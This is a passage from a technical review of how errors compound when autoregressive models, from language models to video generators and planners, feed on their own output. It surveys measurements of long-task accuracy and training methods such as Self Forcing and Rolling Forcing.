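The second commenter later suggested that a model's ability to recover depends on the type of mistake. The internet contains many small grammatical slips followed by correct text, so a model can learn to carry on after one. Few people publish a flawed scientific argument and show how they noticed and fixed the flaw. A model trained only on internet text would recover from bad grammar more easily than from bad reasoning.

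Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question the constant error rate instead. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the others become more predictable as a text goes on. With $k$ such key tokens in a text of $n$, they estimate

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $e_{\text{non}}$ approaches zero. If 9% of tokens are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the others are always right, a text of 1,000 tokens is correct 40% of the time.

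That improves on 0.004%, but the decay is still exponential, with a half-life of about 770 tokens instead of 70. The decay stops being exponential only if $k$ grows more slowly than $n$. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but their main evidence, a measurement that about 9% of tokens are key, doesn't test this. They describe their work as a synthesis of other results and fitted no curves of accuracy against length.

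### Adding a chance of repair

The simplest way to drop the third assumption is to model the text as a chain with two states, right and wrong. At each step, a right text goes wrong with probability $e$, and a wrong one becomes right again with probability $r$. The share of wrong steps approaches $e/(e+r)$. The table uses $e=0.001$.

| Chance of repair per step | Wrong steps in 1,000 | Wrong steps in 10,000 | Chance that step 1,000 is right |
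|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 9,001 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 284 | 4,750 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 83 | 901 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 99 | 99% |

A 10% chance of repair cuts the number of wrong steps in 1,000 from 368 to about 10. The second row matches the earlier example of a model that copies a bit and sometimes flips it.

The chance of a text with no mistakes is 37% in every row. Repair therefore helps when the final answer or the share of good steps matters, but not when every step must be right. Repair is also another example of contraction. If one copy of the chain starts right and another starts wrong, the difference between their distributions is multiplied by $1-e-r$ at each step, which is 0.899 in the last row.

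Miranda proposes using a program that checks mathematical proofs to judge outputs of different lengths, then comparing how well the two models, a constant rate and a chain with repair, fit the success rates. The proposal includes no measurements, but other researchers have measured related quantities.

### Early measurements

Arora and colleagues, who applied the quadratic bound to language models, also measured how quickly errors accumulate in practice. They had a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters continue 20,000 openings from Wikipedia articles, each 50 tokens long, to a total of at most 512 tokens. They used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text as a stand-in for the true next-token distribution.

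The paper's main measure is *excess error*, the percentage by which the total error on the model's own text exceeds what the total would be at the average error rate on real text. Excess error was 61% for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, though a caption in the paper gives the figure as over 70%. It was 39% for ordinary sampling and 25% for sampling at a temperature of 1.2.

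The total error on sampled text was therefore 1.4 times the linear estimate, while the quadratic bound would allow several hundred times that estimate. The researchers found that the excess, as a fraction of the linear estimate, grows almost in proportion to length, so they describe the growth of the total as near-quadratic. On that pattern, the one-step error at the end of a 500-token text would be about 1.8 times its value on real text, which fits an error rate that rises slowly with length.

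The figure for greedy decoding reflects the decoding rule as well as exposure bias. Training fits a probability for each possible next token, whereas greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. If a writer would choose one word 60% of the time and another 40%, a perfect model gives them the same probabilities, but greedy decoding picks the first word every time. Greedy text is also highly repetitive, scoring 0.90 on a measure of repeated four-token phrases, against 0.19 for sampled text and 0.03 for human text.

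In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found almost no exposure bias. They gave a language model a 20-token prompt from Wikipedia followed by up to 100 more tokens, either from the real article or from the model itself. If exposure bias were serious, the model's next 20 tokens would be much better after the real text. On automatic scores of quality and diversity, the difference was about 1% or less.

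To compare one-step distributions directly, they treated a 16-layer model as the real source of text and trained a smaller model on its samples. The 16-layer model gives the correct next-token distribution after any text, including text the smaller model wrote. Measured in total variation, the smaller model's error on its own output was 1.000 to 1.010 times its teacher-forced error at every length from 20 to 100, with no upward trend. Near-exact copying does not explain these ratios, since the smaller model had a perplexity of 84, against 24 for its source.

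Human raters mostly agreed with the automatic scores. On a quality scale from 0 to 5, they rated continuations of 60-token real passages 3.61 and continuations of the model's own passages 3.59. The gap in how well the continuations fitted their context was larger, about 3%, but part of it came from the lower quality of the model's passages.

Larger errors in the context did lower the quality of the continuation, by about 10% when a random 30% of the tokens in a real passage were replaced. When He and colleagues let the model write for longer before scoring it, the loss in quality shrank, an effect they call *self-recovery*. This resembles the chain with repair, but the text is open-ended, so any sensible continuation is acceptable. They point out that a model that ignores its context would pass their test.

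These results differ from those of Arora and colleagues partly because He and colleagues stopped at 100 tokens. But an excess that grows steadily to 39% at 500 tokens would already raise the one-step error by about 16% at token 100, far above the 1% that He and colleagues found. The choice of measure probably matters too, because Arora and colleagues used KL divergence, which has no upper limit, unlike total variation. Their stand-in for the truth had also been fine-tuned on Wikipedia and the model had not, so some of the excess may reflect GPT-2 drifting away from an encyclopaedic style.

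### The accuracy cliff

Recent studies measure errors directly by using tasks with exactly one right answer, such as adding two long numbers. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight such tasks, with 200,000 prompts in total. The tasks included reversing a list and solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and the two Gemini models on three tasks and gave them no access to a calculator or code.

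Both groups found that a constant error rate does not fit their data. Accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks, then falls quickly as tasks get longer. Hou and colleagues rejected the constant rate for all 19 curves, and the length at which accuracy collapsed ranged from 7 to 344 steps.

They fit the curves with a per-step error rate of $\beta_0\alpha^{N-1}$, where $N$ is the number of steps in the task, so accuracy is $\exp(-\beta_0N\alpha^{N-1})$. When $\alpha=1$, this reduces to the constant-rate formula. The fitted values of $\alpha$ range from 1.003 to 1.10, so adding one step to the task raises the error rate at every step by 0.3% to 10%.

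Raju and Netrapalli start from the network's internal computation. They assume that small inaccuracies in *attention*, the mechanism by which a network selects relevant earlier tokens, add up in proportion to the length $c$ of the task. The model makes a mistake when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate $r$ (not the repair probability above) and the number $q$ of directions in which an error can point. For $q=2$ it reduces to

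$$\text{accuracy}=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The table compares the three laws when all of them give 63% at length 100, with $\alpha=1.01$ and $q=2$.

| Length | Constant rate | Hou and colleagues | Raju and Netrapalli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 8% | 22% |
| 500 | 10% | 0% | 4% |
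| 1,000 | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Both alternatives start with a rising error rate, but they differ at long lengths. In Raju and Netrapalli's model, each input has its own random level of inaccuracy. The inputs that a model still gets right at great length are the ones with an unusually low level, so accuracy falls more and more slowly in relative terms. It ends up proportional to $c^{-q}$. (The paper gives twice this exponent, which must be a slip, since the formula itself yields $c^{-q}$.)

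It is hard to tell from the data which tail is right, because at an accuracy of 1%, the usual 200 attempts per length would yield about two successes. Hou and colleagues also found that several other formulas fit about as well as their own, and that one of them fits better on 14 of the 19 curves. Raju and Netrapalli report systematic deviations in some cases and one task on which their formula failed completely. The plateau and the drop are well established, but the exact curve and its cause are not.

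In one task used by Hou and colleagues, the model replaces each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. The right answer at one position doesn't depend on any other, so a wrong letter can't make the following answers wrong in the way that a wrong carry can in addition. The error rate still rises with length, so the increase must come from something else, such as the length of the text or the presence of mistakes in it. Because the experiment compares separate runs of different lengths, it can't show whether errors become more frequent towards the end of a run or are more frequent throughout a longer one.

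### Mistakes in the model's own context

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) edited the history given to each model so that they could separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes. They gave each model a dictionary that matched five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when models answered directly, without written reasoning, even the best open model in the first test, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right.

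Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each update separately, so correctly adding a number to a wrong total still counted as right. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell, and larger models were no less affected. The history was the same length each time, so the errors caused the drop.

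This is a clear example of exposure bias, and the result is consistent with an error rate that rises as the output gets longer. The researchers call the effect *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow a history full of errors with more errors. The effect also appeared in agents on more realistic benchmarks of household tasks, web shopping and general assistance. Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

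In versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before they answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The system also removes the model's earlier reasoning from the history, and the reasoning still visible at turn 100 did not refer back to earlier answers.

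For these models, one mistake no longer makes the next more likely, so their error rate per step is closer to constant. But even at a constant rate, unless the model recomputes a wrong running total, every later total will also be wrong, including the final answer.

### A million steps with a fresh context each time

If a long or faulty context raises the error rate, a developer can give the model a fresh context at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) applies this approach to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that a single model rarely gets past six disks, or 63 moves. In the paper's system, MAKER, each call to a language model receives only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns one move and the new position.

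In preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed nearly the same as the number of disks grew. This makes sense because the model's input does not depend on the length of the run. But at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is effectively zero, as LeCun's formula predicts.

MAKER therefore asks several times for every move and accepts an answer once it leads all others by $k$ votes. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the accepted move is right with probability

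$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p=0.999$ and $k=3$, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a billion, so the whole run succeeds 99.9% of the time. With $p=0.99$, the run succeeds 34% of the time with a lead of three votes and 99% with a lead of four. The success rate still decays exponentially with the number of steps, but each vote added to the required lead makes the decay rate many times smaller. The lead needed for a given reliability therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. MAKER solved the puzzle without error using a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and a lead of three votes.

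The votes help only if different attempts fail at different steps. In two independent runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move was wrong both times, though one move in the full run still needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER also discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, against about 0.1% for shorter ones. Length was therefore associated with error within a single answer too, but this comparison doesn't show that length caused the errors, since a model that has already gone wrong may write more.

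Voting on whole answers works less well. Sinha and colleagues found that it only slightly lengthened the tasks their models could complete. If each step has a 1% error rate, a 1,000-step answer is entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts, so there is seldom a right answer to vote for. Answers have to be checked before errors accumulate. This is easy in the puzzle because the position of the disks is enough to work out the next step. An essay or a large program can't be summarized so briefly, and two good continuations rarely match word for word.

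### How long a task models can complete

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could perform in a single answer while staying at least 80% accurate. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate were constant, these figures would correspond to one error in about 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test gives only one point on each model's curve, so it can't show whether the rate was constant. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six additions.

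Under LeCun's assumptions, the length at which a model succeeds with probability $s$ is $\ln s/\ln(1-e)$, or about $0.69/e$ for $s=0.5$. Halving the error rate $e$ roughly doubles this length, so the formula doesn't set a fixed limit on useful output. Sinha and colleagues relate this to a 2025 result from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time had been doubling every seven months. If each model's error rate stays constant throughout its output, halving that rate every seven months would be enough to produce this trend, even though each gain in per-step accuracy would be smaller than the last.

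Longer tasks are much harder to reach if the error rate rises with length. In Hou and colleagues' formula with $\alpha=1.01$, moving the 50% point from 100 steps to 200 requires a basic error rate $\beta_0$ that is 5.4 times lower, and moving it from 200 to 400 requires a further 15-fold reduction. For the 50% point to keep doubling steadily, accuracy would have to improve very rapidly or $\alpha$ would have to fall.

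METR's figures can't distinguish between these possibilities, because METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs to do it, not by how many steps the model takes. Software agents can also run their code, read the error message and try again, so they can repair many of their wrong steps. A doubling of task length could come from fewer errors, better repair or both.

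## What slows the drift, and does training on the model's own output cure it?

A rollout can stay usable for longer if it covers the same length in fewer steps, if each step is more accurate on generated histories, if each step is less sensitive to flawed input, or if flaws leave the context sooner. Most remedies improve one of these but reduce one-step accuracy or memory.

### Fewer, larger steps

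A generator that produces frames or events in blocks feeds its output back less often. *Latent Block-Diffusion Temporal Point Processes* gives Wasserstein bounds in which error builds up over blocks instead of single events. The bounds assume that each block is accurate and that the model is stable to changes in its history.

The geometric sum shows when this helps. Suppose one step stretches a difference by up to $K$, so that a block of $B$ steps stretches it by up to $K^B$. Let $\varepsilon_B$ be the error in the last state of a block that starts from an exact input. Comparing the two sums, blocks lower the bound exactly when

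$$\varepsilon_B<\varepsilon\,(1+K+\dots+K^{B-1}).$$

The right-hand side is the error that $B$ single steps would have accumulated. With $K=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and blocks of 16, the block error has to stay below 0.16. If it is 0.05, the bound after 320 events is 1.0 instead of 3.2. Larger blocks are harder to learn, and the paper's experiments show a trade-off between block size and quality. The generator also commits to a whole block before it can respond to new input, which matters for a robot or a video that a user steers.

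### Where the right answer comes from

Accuracy on generated histories is harder to train, because nobody has recorded what really follows a state that only the model has produced.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, whose bound $uH\varepsilon$ came up earlier, get the answer from an expert. Their algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), first trains a model on the expert's recordings. Each round then runs the current model, has the expert label every state it reached with the right action, and retrains on all the data collected so far. The model's loss on each round's new data, before retraining, is its own-output error, because those data come from its own rollouts. If the average of these losses over many rounds is close to the loss of the best single model in hindsight, at least one of the trained models has an own-output error about that low.

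A numerical solver can serve as the expert for a learned simulator. Text and video usually have no such expert, so the early alternatives reuse the recorded data instead.

Data as Demonstrator, the method that corrected the slot-car model, runs the model along a recorded sequence and adds training pairs that map each predicted state to the next recorded one. Suppose the true rule adds 1, the recording goes 0, 1, 2, and the model's first prediction is 1.1. The method adds a pair that maps 1.1 to 2, although the true rule maps it to 2.1. Such pairs teach the model to return to the recording, which slows compounding and is consistent with the slot-car model's growth factor falling below 1, but the rule they teach is slightly wrong.

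The *pushforward trick*, introduced for learned simulators in *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* (Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling, 2022), builds the same idea into each training update. The model takes one step from a recorded state and a second from its own output, and the loss compares the second output with the recorded state at that time. Gradients flow only through the second step. The target is off by at most $K_P$ times the first step's error, which is tolerable over a short unroll. Over a long unroll of a chaotic system, the recorded state is unrelated to the generated one, so the best the model can do is predict an average.

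For text, Bengio and colleagues proposed *scheduled sampling*. At each position in a training sequence, the model receives the real previous token with probability $p$, and otherwise a token sampled from its own prediction. The target is always the real next token. The probability $p$ starts at 1 and falls during training.

Ferenc Huszár (2015) argued in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that this objective does not recover the true distribution, even with unlimited data. Suppose the only real texts are "New York" and "Los Angeles", each with probability one half. When the training text is "New York" and the model samples "Los" as the first word, it is trained to follow "Los" with "York". The sampled word is independent of the training text, so at $p=0$ the model learns to follow either first word with "York" or "Angeles" equally often, and half of its texts are "Los York" or "New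 Angeles". At $p=0.5$ a quarter of its texts are still wrong, whereas teacher forcing gets this example right.

Each word still appears at each position with the correct frequency, but the distribution over whole sequences is wrong. Scheduled sampling may still help a model that would otherwise fail badly on its own output, but it does so by making the model rely less on its history.

### Noise in the context

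Another approach adds noise to the history so that the model becomes less sensitive to flaws in it. Most video generators are *diffusion models*, which already train on noisy frames. Training mixes a real frame $x$ with Gaussian noise $z$ to get $x_t=(1-t)x+tz$ and teaches a network to predict the direction from the frame to the noise. To generate a frame, the model starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted direction backwards to $t=0$, in about 50 steps or, after further training, in four or five.

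*Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Martí Monsó and colleagues, 2024) gave every frame of a training video its own random noise level, so the network learns to continue from histories that range from clean to almost pure noise. When the model runs, a developer can add a little noise to the frames it has already generated and give the network that noise level as an input, so that it relies less on their details.

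The effect on the bound is easy to quantify. If two histories a distance $d$ apart both receive Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the total variation between them is at most $d/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. A model that sees only the noisy versions cannot react to the difference more strongly than that. If no two outputs are more than $D$ apart, its Lipschitz constant is

$$K_Q\le\frac{D}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

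whatever its weights. With $D=1$, noise of 0.4 is just enough to bring the limit below 1.

In a real video model, the limit is much weaker. One compressed frame of Wan2.1, an open video model that most of the systems below build on, has 99,840 values. If a colour drift shifts every value by 0.01, the shifted frame is about 3.2 from the original. That is sixteen times the noise level at $\sigma=0.2$, so the drift stays plainly visible under noise that hides any single value's error. This may be why noise did not help when *Clean Forcing* tested it. Over 50 seconds, the base model lost 11.3 points on an automatic image-quality score that compares the first fifth of a video with the whole, and it lost 12.1 with noise of 0.2 in its context.

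More noise also hides details that the next frame should preserve. *Rolling Forcing* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main drawback of corrupting the history, because the model no longer has clean frames to refer to and the video becomes less consistent.

*End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) degrades the training history with the model's own errors instead of generic noise. The method adds noise to a real frame up to some level $t_s$, and the current model removes it, given earlier frames degraded in the same way. The model then trains to predict the real next frame from this degraded history.

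The level $t_s$ sets how far the degraded history is from the real one. The method is teacher forcing at $t_s=0$, while at $t_s=1$ the history retains nothing of the real video and the target has the same flaw as in scheduled sampling. Guo and colleagues therefore mostly draw intermediate values, with more weight on low ones, and warn that high values let the content drift. They report quality comparable to that of systems that learn from a teacher model, and better consistency on longer videos.

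### Self Forcing

Training that matches whole distributions doesn't need a target for each output. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from a version of Wan2.1 that generates five-second clips. During training, the model generates a complete clip from its own earlier frames, as it does in use. The loss compares the distribution of these clips with that of real ones.

The comparison uses the *score*, the gradient of a distribution's log density, which a diffusion model estimates as a by-product of removing noise. A frozen diffusion model supplies the score $s_{\text{real}}$ of real videos, and a second one, which trains continually on the generator's output, supplies the score $s_{\text{gen}}$ of generated ones. The training signal for a generated clip $\hat x$, after adding noise to get $\hat x_t$, is

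$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(s_{\text{real}}(\hat x_t)-s_{\text{gen}}(\hat x_t)\big)\frac{\partial\hat x}{\partial\theta}\Big].$$

For example, let real data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the generator produce mean $m$ and the same variance. The scores at a point $x$ are $-x$ and $-(x-m)$, so their difference is $-m$ everywhere. Shifting every sample by $-m$ moves the generator's mean to 0, and calculating this shift doesn't require the correct output for any individual sample.

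To save memory, Huang and colleagues use four denoising steps per frame and send gradients through only one of them, chosen at random. They also block gradients from later frames to earlier ones. Training takes about an hour and a half on 64 GPUs.

Their controlled comparison on five-second clips is the clearest evidence that the choice of training histories matters. The clips are scored from 0 to 100 with VBench, a set of automatic quality measures. Each clip has 21 compressed frames, which the model generates either in seven chunks of three or one at a time.

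| Histories in training | Loss | Score, 7 steps | Score, 21 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| real (teacher forcing) | one-step denoising | 83.58 | 80.34 |
| real with noise (Diffusion Forcing) | one-step denoising | 82.95 | 77.24 |
| real | distribution matching | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| real with noise | distribution matching | 82.76 | 80.56 |
| generated (Self Forcing) | distribution matching | 84.31 | 84.26 |

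Tripling the number of steps lowers the score of every other method by at least 2 points but leaves Self Forcing's almost unchanged. The distribution-matching loss is not enough by itself, because when the histories are real, it matches the distribution of clips that the model never produces in use. The original Wan2.1, which generates all frames of a clip together, scores 84.26, so on five-second clips Self Forcing eliminated the measurable drop in score from generating step by step.

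The loss also has to score the clip as a whole. *AAD-1* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that use a single denoising step per chunk and learn from a *discriminator*, a network trained to tell real videos from generated ones. When the discriminator saw only past frames, or scored frames separately, the videos tended to freeze near their first frame. Each frame looked realistic given the one before it, but a discriminator that saw the whole clip and gave it one score could detect the loss of motion.

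### Own-output error and the length of a sequence

The loss in Self Forcing has a direct link to the own-output error. Suppose that at every step $h$, the KL divergence from the model's next-step distribution to the real one, averaged over histories the model generates, is at most $\eta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid w_{<h})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid w_{<h})\big)\Big]\le\eta .$$

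Then the KL divergence between whole sequences is at most $H\eta$. The proof is the chain rule for KL from the discussion of teacher forcing, with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged. Each of the $H$ terms is then a one-step KL on the model's own histories, which is at most $\eta$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_{1:H}\,\|\,P_{1:H})=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid w_{<h})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid w_{<h})\big)\Big]\le H\eta .$$

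With $\eta=0.001$, the sequence KL is at most 0.1 after 100 steps, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation is at most about 0.22. The bound has no second factor of $H$ because the average already runs over the histories that the model visits.

Teacher-forced KL errors add up to a whole-sequence divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P_{1:H}\,\|\,Q_{1:H})$, although Huang and colleagues describe teacher forcing as matching one frame at a time, in contrast to their whole-video loss. Their loss differs in the direction of the divergence, and therefore in the histories over which the errors are averaged.

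The direction of the KL divergence determines whether a model's behaviour after a mistake matters. Suppose again that a model makes a mistake with probability 0.001 per token, and that people make the same mistake once in a million tokens. After the mistake, one version of the model continues sensibly, while another writes tokens that are each a thousand times less likely in human text than in its own. Their teacher-forced losses are practically the same, because human text so rarely contains the mistake. Over 1,000 tokens, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is about 6 nats for the first version and about 2,500 for the second, so training to minimise this divergence would correct what the second version writes after a mistake.

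The proposition does not guarantee that $\eta$ is small or constant along the sequence. For the second model it grows to more than 4 nats per token by the end of the text. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ also does little to preserve variety. If real videos turn left and right equally often and a model's videos always turn left, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is only $\ln2$, about 0.69, while $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is infinite. Self Forcing measures the divergence after adding noise, which can shrink it but not increase it, and uses a teacher's estimate in place of the real distribution.

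### Beyond the trained length

The frozen teacher in Self Forcing models five-second videos, so the training does not directly constrain what the model generates at the thirtieth second. Huang and colleagues report that quality still declines in videos much longer than the training clips, and Liu and colleagues found severe error accumulation at those lengths.

Rolling Forcing addresses this with two changes. First, the model denoises five chunks at once, with more noise on the later ones, and outputs one clean chunk per pass, so frames in the window can adjust to one another before any of them becomes final. Second, the model permanently keeps its first few frames in the context as an *attention sink*, along with a short window of recent frames.

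The sink works like a periodic refresh. Suppose each chunk copies the colour of the last one with an error of 0.001 in the same direction. After 1,000 chunks the colour is off by 1. If each chunk instead takes 90% of its colour from the last chunk and 10% from the first, only 90% of the existing error carries over each time, and the total levels off at 0.01. But the sink also pulls colours back when they should change, as in a sunset. The million-step puzzle solver in the last section could refresh its context completely because the position of the disks held everything it needed.

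Liu and colleagues measured *quality drift*, the absolute difference in an image-quality score between the first and last five seconds of 30-second videos. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on other prompts in *Trajectory Forcing*.

| Model | Drift in Liu and colleagues' test | Drift in the *Trajectory Forcing* test |
|---|---|---|
| CausVid (trained on noisy real histories) | 2.18 | 2.72 |
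| Self Forcing | 1.66 | 2.21 |
| Rolling Forcing | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Trajectory Forcing | | 1.38 |

The near-zero drift did not fully replicate, though Rolling Forcing kept a clear lead. The measure also tracks only changes in quality, so a video that is equally poor from start to finish scores 0.

In Liu and colleagues' ablations, removing the sink raised the drift to 4.63, and removing the rolling window from both training and generation raised it to 0.89. Removing the window only at generation, which again creates a mismatch between training and use, raised it to 5.53. In the second test, Self Forcing ran with a sink added at generation, and its drift was still 2.21, so a sink seems to help less when added afterwards than when it is part of the whole design.

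The *Trajectory Forcing* paper notes that colour shifts and blurring remain even in systems that train on their own rollouts. Exposure bias is therefore not the only cause, as one would expect if small errors also compound under an accurate rule. The paper proposes giving the model a rough, half-finished estimate of the earlier chunks while the new chunk is still mostly noise, and more finished estimates as the new chunk sharpens.

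On five-second clips, this method scored 85.15 on VBench, against 84.31 for Self Forcing. On 30-second videos it had the best overall quality, 73.98 against 71.06 for Self Forcing and 71.39 for Rolling Forcing, but it drifted more than twice as much as Rolling Forcing. A method can therefore lead on overall quality without leading on stability over time.

### Correcting a finished model

Clean Forcing leaves the base model frozen and trains an add-on with 5.9 million parameters, 0.4% of the model's size. It compared the frozen model's predictions for the same partly denoised chunk from a drifted rollout, once with the drifted history and once with a clean one. About 95% of the difference between the two predictions stayed the same when the random noise changed, so most of the drift was a systematic error that a network could learn to undo.

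The developers train the add-on so that the model's prediction from a drifted history matches the frozen model's prediction from the clean history. In a second stage, they generate new rollouts with the add-on active and add them to the training data, as in DAgger. They also penalise each prediction for the drift it causes in the next chunk. The clean histories can come from Wan2.1, which produces five-second clips without drift when it generates all frames together.

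On 50-second videos, the loss of image quality fell from 11.3 points to 1.7 with no real videos in training, and to −0.2 with 40 real clips. Self Forcing lost 1.1 points on the same prompts. The share of videos with substantial motion rose from 30% to 49%, so the stability did not come from frozen footage. Thirty-three raters compared excerpts from the last ten seconds and preferred the version with real clips over Self Forcing in 84% of judgments. They showed no clear preference between it and SkyReels-V2, a model trained with much more compute.

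The training took about one day on a single GPU. Like Data as Demonstrator, the method treats a drifted history as a damaged copy of a known clean one, so its labels are right only to the extent that this is true. The developers found that pairing a generated history with a state from a different scene increased the drift.

### The memory bottleneck

Long videos also contain errors that better visual quality would not fix. *Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a game video in which the camera turns to the sky and back, and the scene below has changed. The generator had only frames of sky in its context, so it produced a new landscape.

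Their theorem bounds the KL divergence between real and generated videos by a sum over steps. Each step contributes errors from the network and the denoising procedure, plus any information about the next frames that is in the distant past but not in the context. They call this last term the *memory bottleneck*. If an earlier frame showed a door that was equally likely to be red or blue, the context shows only sky, and the next frames show the door again, the term is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

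More training data of the same kind cannot remove this error. Suppose a learner sees clips of the door followed by sky, and clips of sky followed by the door, but never one long clip with all three parts. These clips are identical whether the door keeps its colour or always changes it. The safest guess is fifty-fifty, which is 0.69 nats from both possibilities. For three yes-or-no variables with missing information $s$, the theorem guarantees an error of at least $s^2/2$ with probability one half in the worst case. That bound is 0.24 here, well below the 0.69 nats of the fifty-fifty guess.

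A longer context helps. The researchers tested whether a model could reproduce the walls and floors of a maze it had already seen.

| Frames in memory | Seen 0–16 frames ago | 16–48 frames ago | 48–112 frames ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| 48 | 44% | 32% | 0% |
| 112 | 48% | 28% | 23% |
| 48, compressed to 8 | 28% | 22% | 0% |

Among the compressed versions, the models with better memory also lost image quality faster. The researchers suggest that a model that extracts more from past frames also extracts more of their errors. The same trade-off makes error easy to bound in systems that forget their past, and it limits how much noise, short windows and sinks can help when a model has to remember earlier parts of a video.

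### Better predictions and better plans

A robot's planner may use rollouts to compare many possible action sequences, then carry out the one with the best predicted outcome. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on rollouts does not improve such plans, even when it improves predictions.

Let $D(u)$ be the true cost of a plan $u$, $\hat D(u)$ the predicted cost, and $g$ the largest gap between them over all candidates. If $\hat u$ is the plan with the lowest predicted cost and $u^*$ the truly best one, then

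$$D(\hat u)\le\hat D(\hat u)+g\le\hat D(u^*)+g\le D(u^*)+2g .$$

The loss from using the model is thus at most $2g$, but a small average prediction error does not guarantee a small $g$. Suppose a planner compares 300 plans, the best of which costs 1. The model predicts the cost of 299 plans exactly but predicts 0 for the other, which really costs 10. Its average error is only 0.033, but the planner picks the mispredicted plan. If the model had overestimated that plan's cost instead, the planner would still have picked the best plan.

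The paper calls such an underestimate a *hole*. Holes tend to lie in states that neither the recordings nor rollout training on recorded action sequences reaches. The paper therefore concludes that rollout training leaves success unchanged. This conclusion goes further than the proof, which shows only that a low average error cannot rule out holes. Rollout training might still remove some of them.

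The experiments do not settle whether training on the model's own output helps. On a pushing task, models trained on one-step predictions succeeded in 84%, 78% and 92% of trials, and models trained on rollouts succeeded in 92%, 90% and 92%. The averages differ by 6.7 points, with a standard error of about 4, and the 78% run accounts for much of the difference. On a navigation task, the averages were 88.0% for one-step training and 88.7% for rollout training.

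There is stronger evidence that prediction error is a poor guide to planning. Across all runs, the rank correlation with planning success was 0.02 for validation loss and 0.62 for a measure of rollout accuracy on the states the planner reaches. A developer can collect real outcomes in those states and add them to the training data, which is DAgger with the environment as the expert.

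## What can a worst-case bound over the horizon show, and what can it not?

In the planning example, one badly mispredicted plan out of 300 misled the planner, even though the average error was small. A guarantee that covers every plan, every starting state or every step has to be a worst-case bound. But a bound can be worst case in one sense and an average in another.

### Worst over what?

The bound on $\delta_n$ from Asadi and colleagues is worst case over *states*, because its $\varepsilon$ also covers states that no rollout reaches. The versions that use the own-output error replace this worst case with an average.

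A bound can also be worst case over *steps*. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models*, forecast sales of products that have little or no sales history. Their model keeps a summary of everything known so far, called the latent state, samples the next value from it and updates the summary with that sample. They compare the trained model with the best one its architecture allows. The error $\Delta_t$ is the average Wasserstein distance between the two models' forecasts at step $t$, each made from its own latent state. Their theorem bounds the largest of these errors,

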